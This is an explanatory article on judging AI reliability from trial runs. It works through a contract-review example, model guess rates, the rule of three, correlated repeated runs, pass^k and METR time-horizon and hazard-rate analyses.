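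For some of these models, the published figures are enough to work out the results per 100 questions. Argon answers about 48% correctly and Carbon 58%. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It gives incorrect answers to half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so if a is its accuracy, then a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48, and a is about 65%.

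| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of definite answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) Opus 5.5 gives 17 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also 15 more wrong ones. About one in five of its definite answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 of Argon's. Argon is therefore better once a wrong answer does a little more harm than a right answer does good. Someone brainstorming might reasonably prefer Opus, but someone who files answers without reading them should prefer Argon.

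A trial on easy cases can't reveal this difference, because both models answer those correctly. The difference appears only on questions the models can't answer, where Argon nearly always declines and GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more often than not. Users are also least likely to notice wrong answers to these questions.

The rate can change a lot between versions and settings. On the earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised edition, the next Astra guessed more than the one it replaced. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, where effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. (Results from the two editions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 15% on the earlier one.) A user who tried last month's model,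 or this month's at another setting, may have seen quite different behavior.

The spread also shows that capable models don't have to guess heavily, though the models of 2023 might have suggested they did. But a low rate doesn't prove skill, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guesses on only 8%, less than most of the far stronger models. All these figures concern recalled facts. A system that is given the contract may invent a notice period much less often than it would guess at an obscure date, or it may leave the notice period out, which the test doesn't measure.

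### Uneven performance on tasks that look alike

So far the cases have lined up from easy to hard. Users also meet a different surprise, in which a system does one task perfectly and fails another that looks just like it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives an economist's account of why this happens and why users struggle with it. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The model rests on four assumptions:

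- Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer changes from one task to the next in a random, jagged way (a Brownian motion). The further apart two tasks are, the more their answers can differ.
- The AI has the right answer at certain points on the line. These are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length.
- Between two such points, the AI makes the best estimate it can by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other.
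- The user can't see where the points are.

For a task x between neighbouring known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle, where it is 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and 2 for a gap of length 8. The average error over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans illustrates the main result with a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and the spans between them alternate between 2 metres, which are stiff, and 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When pylons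 are placed at random, with an average of λ per unit length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), double the error calculated from the average gap.

So a user who can't see the gaps should rely on the AI for everything only if they can tolerate an average squared error of at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see them does better, because they can use the AI near the pylons and do the rest themselves. Gans argues that users can be slow to learn from experience where the gaps are, especially when tasks differ in many ways at once.

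In this analogy, making the AI bigger means adding pylons. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every crossing safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the long spans. Similarly, a bigger AI's average scores improve, but its performance stays proportionally as uneven as before.

Under the same assumptions, a few nearby cases can establish little. Two tasks a distance d apart lie in the same gap only if there is no pylon between them, which has probability e^(−λd) when pylons are placed randomly. If the average gap is 5 metres, two tasks share a gap 82% of the time when they are 1 metre apart, 37% of the time at 5 metres, and 5% of the time at 15 metres. If the tasks lie in different gaps, a good answer to one is evidence that the AI is good in general, but not about the other task's particular gap.

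Users don't know how close a task is to the examples an AI system learned from. Two supplier contracts of the same length may look similar to a manager but be very different for the system, perhaps because one states its obligations in sentences and the other in a table. Ten contracts from one supplier could easily all be close to the same few training examples. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the system learned from similar examples, since its estimates on unfamiliar tasks are sometimes right by chance.

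Some of this theory's conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. The gaps stay uneven as pylons are added because the model places new ones at random. A developer who filled the widest gaps first would make the bridge more even, and with equal 5-metre spans the walker's average would be 5 metres instead of 6.8. In the model, growth also never makes performance on any task worse, but real updates sometimes do, as GPT-6.2 Sol's 14-point loss suggests. The inspection paradox raises the risk only relative to a trial that counts each gap once. A manager who draws contracts at random from the real pile samples long spans as often as they occur in the work. In practice, the theory implies that checking similar cases can give the user the same information several times.

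### What a failed easy case means

Suppose the system reads a two-page contract and leaves out the payment date, which is in the first paragraph. The manager may conclude that it can't handle long contracts, assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI. Whether that's right depends on difficulty concordance, the extent to which the system makes more errors on tasks people find harder.

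If concordance is perfect, the system passes every case below some threshold of difficulty and fails every case above it, so a system that fails an easy case will also fail every harder one. Passing an easy case is much weaker evidence. Suppose the easy case has a human difficulty of 20 and the hard one 80, and that before the trial the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that the system passes the hard case is then 20%. If it fails the easy case, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the threshold is between 20 and 100, and the chance rises only to 20 / 80, or 25%.

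Now suppose the system also slips at random on 10% of the cases below its threshold, whatever their difficulty. It can then fail the easy case because its threshold is too low (probability 0.2) or because it slips (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), for a total probability of 0.28. The probability that it slips on the easy case but passes the hard one is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, where 0.2 is the probability that its threshold is above the hard case. If the system fails the easy case, it therefore has about a 6% chance of passing the hard one (0.018 / 0.28).

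The result changes again if the user already has good evidence that the system is strong. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that its threshold is below 20 and a 50% chance that it is above 80, and the slip rate is still 10%. Then nearly every failure on an easy task is a slip.

| What the user believes beforehand | Chance of passing the hard case before the trial | After an easy pass | After an easy failure |
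|---|---|---|---|
| Any threshold is equally likely, no slips | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Any threshold is equally likely, 10% slips | 18% | 22.5% | 6% |
| The system is probably strong, 10% slips | 45% | 45.5% | 41% |

An easy failure greatly lowers the user's estimate for hard cases in the first row and barely changes it in the last. If errors had nothing to do with human difficulty, neither passing nor failing an easy check would change that estimate. The models of 2020 to 2023 fell between these extremes, since difficulty predicted their errors but they also failed on some easy cases. Someone trying a leading model today is probably closer to the last row, with strong reason to think it can do difficult work and some reason to expect odd lapses. That person shouldn't rule out using the model for long contracts because it handled one short contract badly.

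Passing a hard case also becomes weaker evidence that a system will pass easier ones. If concordance were perfect, a single hard case would be the most efficient test, because passing it would guarantee success on everything easier. But a system that slips on 10% of cases will still fail one easy case in ten after passing the hard one. For example, o1-preview solved "electroluminescence" but failed on "yummy".

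A failure on an easy contract is direct evidence against the system's reliability on short contracts, which are half the firm's work, whatever it implies about long ones. Its implications for other contracts also depend on whether it repeats. If the system omits the payment date every time it reads that contract, it probably handles some feature of the contract badly, such as the layout, and may fail on other contracts with the same feature, whether long or short. If it finds the date on the next four runs, the failure looks more like a random slip, and the system has many more chances to slip on a long contract with 40 obligations than on a short one with four.

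## How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the manager does the first two steps properly, so that the ten contracts are a fair sample of the pile and comparing each list with one a lawyer made earlier would reveal any mistake. Even if all ten lists are perfect, the system could still fail fairly often, because ten is a small sample.

### The failure rates that a clean record rules out

If the system fails on a share p of the pile, it passes n randomly drawn contracts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At the true failure rate of 11.5%, that gives the 29% chance of ten straight passes found earlier. Statisticians usually stop believing in a failure rate when it would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

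p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Quality engineers rearrange the same formula to find how many samples they need. According to Jose (2023), 22 flawless samples give 90% confidence that a process is at least 90% reliable, and 59 give 95% confidence that it is at least 95% reliable.

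The 95% means that if the system's failure rate were 26% or more, it would pass ten times in a row at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 26%.

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate considerably. Nine passes out of ten put the limit at 39%, and a trial with one failure needs 93 probes to bring it down to 5%, compared with 59 for a trial with none. A manager who blames the one bad list on a poor scan and then reports nine out of nine is using the wrong row of the table, unless the real work has no poor scans.

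### What the manager believed beforehand

To say how probable a failure rate is, the manager needs a prior, a starting belief about that rate. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose two numbers, a and b, act like counts of earlier failures and earlier passes. The expected failure rate is a / (a + b) before the trial and a / (a + b + n) after n passes in a row. Given the prior, the failure rate has a 95% chance of being under the limits shown below.

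| Prior belief | Expected rate before | After 10 passes | Limit after 10 passes | Limit after 299 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Sceptical (a = 2, b = 8) | 20% | 10% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Confident (a = 1, b = 49) | 2% | 1.7% | 5% | 0.9% |

After ten passes the answer depends mostly on the prior. The confident manager ends up with a limit of 5%, but it was already 6% before the trial, so the ten contracts contributed very little. After 299 passes the three managers nearly agree. (The sceptic starts with a lower expected rate than the person with no opinion but ends with a higher one after ten passes, because the sceptic's belief counts as ten earlier cases and the other as only two.)

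A confident prior is reasonable if it comes from similar work, such as another office's records of the same system reading the same kind of contract. Good results on a different kind of work are weaker grounds for one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 8% of its attempts at car insurance tasks.

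### How many successes the stakes demand

Whether a 26% limit is good enough depends on what a failure costs. If a correct list saves s hours and a faulty one costs c hours, handing over the work pays on average when

p < s / (s + c)

If a correct list saves one hour and a missed obligation leads to 49 hours of letters and renegotiation, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The manager needs 149 probes with no failures to bring the upper limit below 2%, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3.

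| Cost of a failure, if a success saves 1 hour | Failure rate at which handing over breaks even | Flawless probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 5 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 14 |
| 9 hours | 10% | 29 |
| 49 hours | 2% | 149 |
| 999 hours | 0.1% | 2,995 |

With an 11.5% failure rate and 49 hours lost per failure, the system in the example would lose the firm a net of almost five hours per contract. It would save time only if each failure lost the firm less than about 7.7 hours.

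Testing 149 contracts would take about 51 hours at the checking times assumed earlier, without a lawyer's lists to compare against. Even a system that fails on 1% of contracts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 149 without a failure. The manager can decide in advance to allow one failure, but must then test 236 contracts, and the same system still passes only 32% of the time.

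A manager who only wants to come out ahead on average needs less assurance, and can hand over the work once the expected failure rate drops below 2%. That takes 49 passes for someone who began with no opinion and 91 for the sceptic in the table. Requiring more passes lowers the risk of trusting an AI that fails more often than expected, which matters more to a firm that a few missed obligations could ruin.

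It may take less work to reduce the time lost to each failure. If a half-hour review of each list halves the time saved but cuts the average loss from a failure to 4.5 hours, the threshold rises to 10%. In that case, 29 flawless probes are enough.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a post introducing their research on AI agents, that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. Showing accuracy that high would take about 3,000 to 300,000 probes without a single failure, far more than any spot check includes.

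Marking errors also start to matter when failure rates are this low. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, doesn't report results at a 99% success rate, partly because they would need many more tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google models reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the 26 clean tasks. Some of that gap may be because the clean tasks are easier, but the original set has too many errors to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

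### Running the same contract ten times

An impatient manager might try to reach 149 by running ten contracts fifteen times each. That mostly measures whether the system repeats itself. Two runs on one contract tend to end the same way, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if one run is no guide to the next and 1 if the outcome never changes. Averaging n equally correlated results gives a variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as averaging n independent ones, so the effective sample size is:

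n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, ten runs of one contract give as much evidence as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, separate contracts. More runs hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

Correlations this high are realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven fairly small models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For agents, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question of GAIA, a test of general assistant work, 64 times in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. GPT-5's correlations were between 0.63 and 0.77 depending on difficulty, so ten runs of one question gave as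 much information as single runs of 1.3 to 1.5 different questions. The older GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.30 on the hardest level, where it succeeded 7% of the time.

Mustahsan and colleagues also work out how to spend a fixed number of runs. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task, then the average over n tasks with T runs each has variance:

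σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only more tasks can shrink the first. With ρ = 0.75, running four contracts five times each gives only as much information about the pile as running five contracts once each, even though the same 20 runs could have covered 20 different contracts.

Results on different contracts can be correlated as well. Thirty contracts might come from three suppliers, ten from each, with each supplier using its own template. If ρ is 0.3 between contracts from the same supplier, each batch of ten provides as much evidence as 2.7 independent contracts, and all thirty provide as much as about eight.

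METR found that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, its overall success rate is 50% and ρ is 0.67. Someone who sees it succeed once on a task can then expect it to succeed on the same task again 83% of the time, and after ten successes in a row, more than 99.9% of the time. But its chance on a new task of the same length is still 50%, because the ten successes only show that it can do that one task.

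### Succeeding on every run

Repeated runs are the right way to test consistency, and researchers often report the results as pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. If an AI has success rate p on a task, its chance of succeeding on all of k independent runs is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

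The contract system passes 88.5% of contracts on one run. If each contract gets the same result on every run, the share that passes all five runs (pass^5) is also 88.5%. If every contract of a given length instead has the same independent chance of failing on each run, pass^5 is 0.5 × 0.99^5 + 0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.2 × 0.6^5, or 67%.

Li and colleagues measured this by running each of 507 tasks 20 times. In each run, an agent talked to a simulated customer and used tools to alter records, for example to change a booking or update an insurance claim. A run passed only if the records were correct at the end, with no stray changes.

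| Model | One run | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5's success rate is nine points higher than Kimi-K3's on a single run and 30 points higher when a task counts only if all 20 runs succeed. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed on all 20 runs for only 0.03% of tasks, so most of its successes must come from tasks it nearly always gets right. Qwen3.8-27B is far less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but on 78% of all tasks it passed some runs and failed others. A user who tried it once on one of those tasks could easily conclude either that it can do the task or that it can't.

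Many of the failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes, so someone who read only the agent's final message might have judged them successful.

A firm that runs each contract through the system once gets the single-run rate, so the drop from 66.5% to 47.5% doesn't mean that Opus 5 is worse than its average suggests. Pass^20 matters when the same job recurs, like a monthly report or a standard refund request, or when someone needs to know which jobs are safe to leave unchecked.

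### Whether reliability kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether better models are also steadier and more predictable. Their models run from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and their tasks are 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench. Besides consistency, they measured the other three parts of reliability:

- For robustness, they reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data.
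- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and compared the answer with the result.
- For safety, they had a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and grade the harm.

The overall score averages the first three parts. The researchers leave safety out because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would still get a good average.

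Princeton researchers found that two years of new models had brought only small gains in overall reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Their figures for two generations of Google's Gemini Pro illustrate this.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 |
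| τ-bench: accuracy | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.66 | 0.79 |

On GAIA, the newer model halved the failure rate but closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect reliability score. Its outcome consistency of 0.83 implies that it answered between 18% and 27% of the questions correctly in some of the five runs and incorrectly in others. Rewording the requests cut its accuracy to 86% of the original level.

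The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, though. An agent also gets a higher overall score for taking the same steps in the same order, and on that measure Gemini Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on GAIA. This matters to someone who needs to audit the agent's work, but probably not to a firm that only wants correct lists of obligations. The overall scores also fall in a narrow range. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, the weakest agent has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable one scores only 0.87. Failing the same task every time counts as consistent, so even weak agents get fairly high scores, and strong ones have less room to score higher.

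(Older figures from this project look worse than they should. The original formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, and the post reported scores of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.)

Rabanser and his coauthors concede in the post that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that progress in reliability, though slow relative to accuracy, may not be slow in absolute terms. They expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, so they don't trust a straight-line projection of their early results, which would have reached perfect reliability in three years.

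Later results on newer models are mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of system failures. The stronger model, Sol, did better than Luna mainly because it was more consistent. The share of cases solved at least once in three runs was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found more room for improvement on 17 engineering tasks, where the best system, built on Claude Opus 5, had a pass^3 of 78.8%.

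On harder programming work, the more capable model can be less consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each task five times and counted how often models earned full marks.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full marks at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full marks on all five runs | 9 | 15 |

Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can run a task several times and recognize the good answer, and Astra is better for someone who gets one attempt. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least steady results on individual tasks. Its overall score was still the steadiest because the ups and downs cancelled out across the benchmark, which doesn't help a user with only one task.

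Since models differ this much, a run of successes is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting whatever a change of model, prompt or tool may have affected, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. A manager who gets 100 flawless contracts from one version and then switches to the next can't add 49 more and claim a failure rate below 2%. The old record can still inform the prior, but its weight should depend on how similar the two versions are, which the manager usually can't know without testing the new one.

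## How failure rates change as tasks get longer and harder

Suppose the manager tests 299 short contracts, finds every list correct and can therefore put the failure rate on short contracts below 1%. Most of the failures are on long contracts. To estimate the failure rate on those without testing them, the manager needs a success curve, which plots the probability of success against the difficulty or length of the task. The short contracts show only where the curve starts, so the manager has to infer the rest from what other people know about how AI systems perform on longer work.

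### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR has drawn the best-known success curves. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest take eight hours or more. The researchers then drew a curve for each AI agent in three steps:

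1. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks they relied on estimates instead.)
2. They ran the agent about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.
3. They fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for yes-or-no outcomes, to the logarithm of human time.

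The result is a log-logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β), where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is the slope. A time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a stated chance of success. The 50% horizon is h, since setting t = h gives 1 / (1 + 1). For an 80% chance, (t / h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

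In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. With a slope of 1, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't confidently measure horizons even at 95%.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so reading a hundred short contracts counts as a hundred short tasks, not one long one.

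### The horizons of recent models

METR has had trouble expanding its task suite as fast as the models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

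| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | |

(After METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, its figure for Opus 4.5 was about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert.)

On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of tasks that the newest agents failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

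In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

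The horizons are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which jobs a particular model can do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so an eight-hour horizon could be about 3.5 or 18 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

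The curve also assumes that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. It therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for other work, a trial on five-minute tasks is decent evidence about half-hour tasks, but may make people overconfident about tasks that take an afternoon.

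### Difficulty that length leaves out

METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a program can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. A colleague may still reject code that passes every automatic test. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when the scorer judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

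How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on problems in METR's own code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. Suppose a clerk who knows the firm's suppliers needs 20 minutes for a job. By the same ratios, a newcomer might need between 100 minutes and six hours. For a model with a 26-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the predicted success rate is 97% at 20 minutes, 90% at 100 minutes and 76% at six hours. A manager who bases the prediction on the clerk's time will therefore overestimate how often the model succeeds.

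Recent results from real work follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own research agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the software that runs a finished model). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

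Models also lag on the tasks in the new METR suite that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. But the exact multiples depend on how Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, and messiness is not the only difference between the companies' tasks and METR's. Even if the true multiple were only five, a manager who used METR's curve to predict the success rate on the company's own tasks would badly overestimate it.

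### The same risk in every minute

A curve fitted to data doesn't explain why success falls with length. The simplest explanation comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard is the risk of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard is the same in every minute of human working time:

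P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This could happen if a long task is a chain of small steps and a failure at any step causes the whole task to fail.

The model fits only one number for each agent, and that number determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in Ord's data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

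In the contract example, checking time (five minutes for a short contract, 20 for a medium one and an hour for a long one) can serve as a rough measure of length. If the system fails on 1% of short contracts and the hazard is constant, it should fail on 1 − 0.99^4, or 4%, of medium contracts and 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%, of long ones. The manager would then expect about four failures per 100 contracts. The example instead has 11.5, with failure rates of 10% on medium contracts and 40% on long ones, because the invented system's failure rate rises faster with length than it would under a constant hazard.

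In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has a second number, the shape k:

P(success) = e^(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. With a shape of 1, the hazard is constant. With a lower shape it falls as the task goes on, and with a higher one it rises. The estimated shape was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents are less likely to fail the further they get. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard means higher success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower rates on shorter ones.

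The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter under the Weibull. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 99% horizon is seven minutes under a constant hazard and about 25 seconds under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6.

### Why a curve over many tasks can't show the risk within one

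Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord's new conclusion doesn't follow. METR observes each task at only one length, so the curve's points for one-hour and eight-hour tasks come from different tasks. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the curve can make the hazard appear to fall even when it doesn't fall within any individual task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 5% risk of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% risk per hour.

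| Length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Prediction from the one-hour result, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 44% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 8% |

The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, and almost all its successes at eight hours are on easy ones. Combining the results for all tasks hides this difference and makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works, because the calculated risk of failure falls from 27.5% in the first hour to about 7% an hour between the fourth hour and the eighth.

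Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Exactly the same curve, with a slope of 0.8, can arise whether the hazard within each task falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply, depending on how much the tasks vary. Similarly, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated sufficiently varied tasks, each with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53.

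Running each task more than once recovers some of the missing information. In the example above, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed (0.95² + 0.5²) / 2 = 58% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task. The rates match when the hazard is constant during each task. If the hazard rose during each task, two runs of the same one-hour task would both succeed more often than a single run of a two-hour task would. If it fell, they would both succeed less often.

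Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard, but some fragile evidence of a rising one for the strongest models. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, all five leading models in METR's first data release showed a rising hazard, as did three of five in the second. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the second release for which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models did.

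It also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao proves that end-of-task results generally can't be used to test this assumption, because if the early steps of long tasks are harder, success falls faster with length, and a different hazard could produce the same drop.

### The same steps in a longer task

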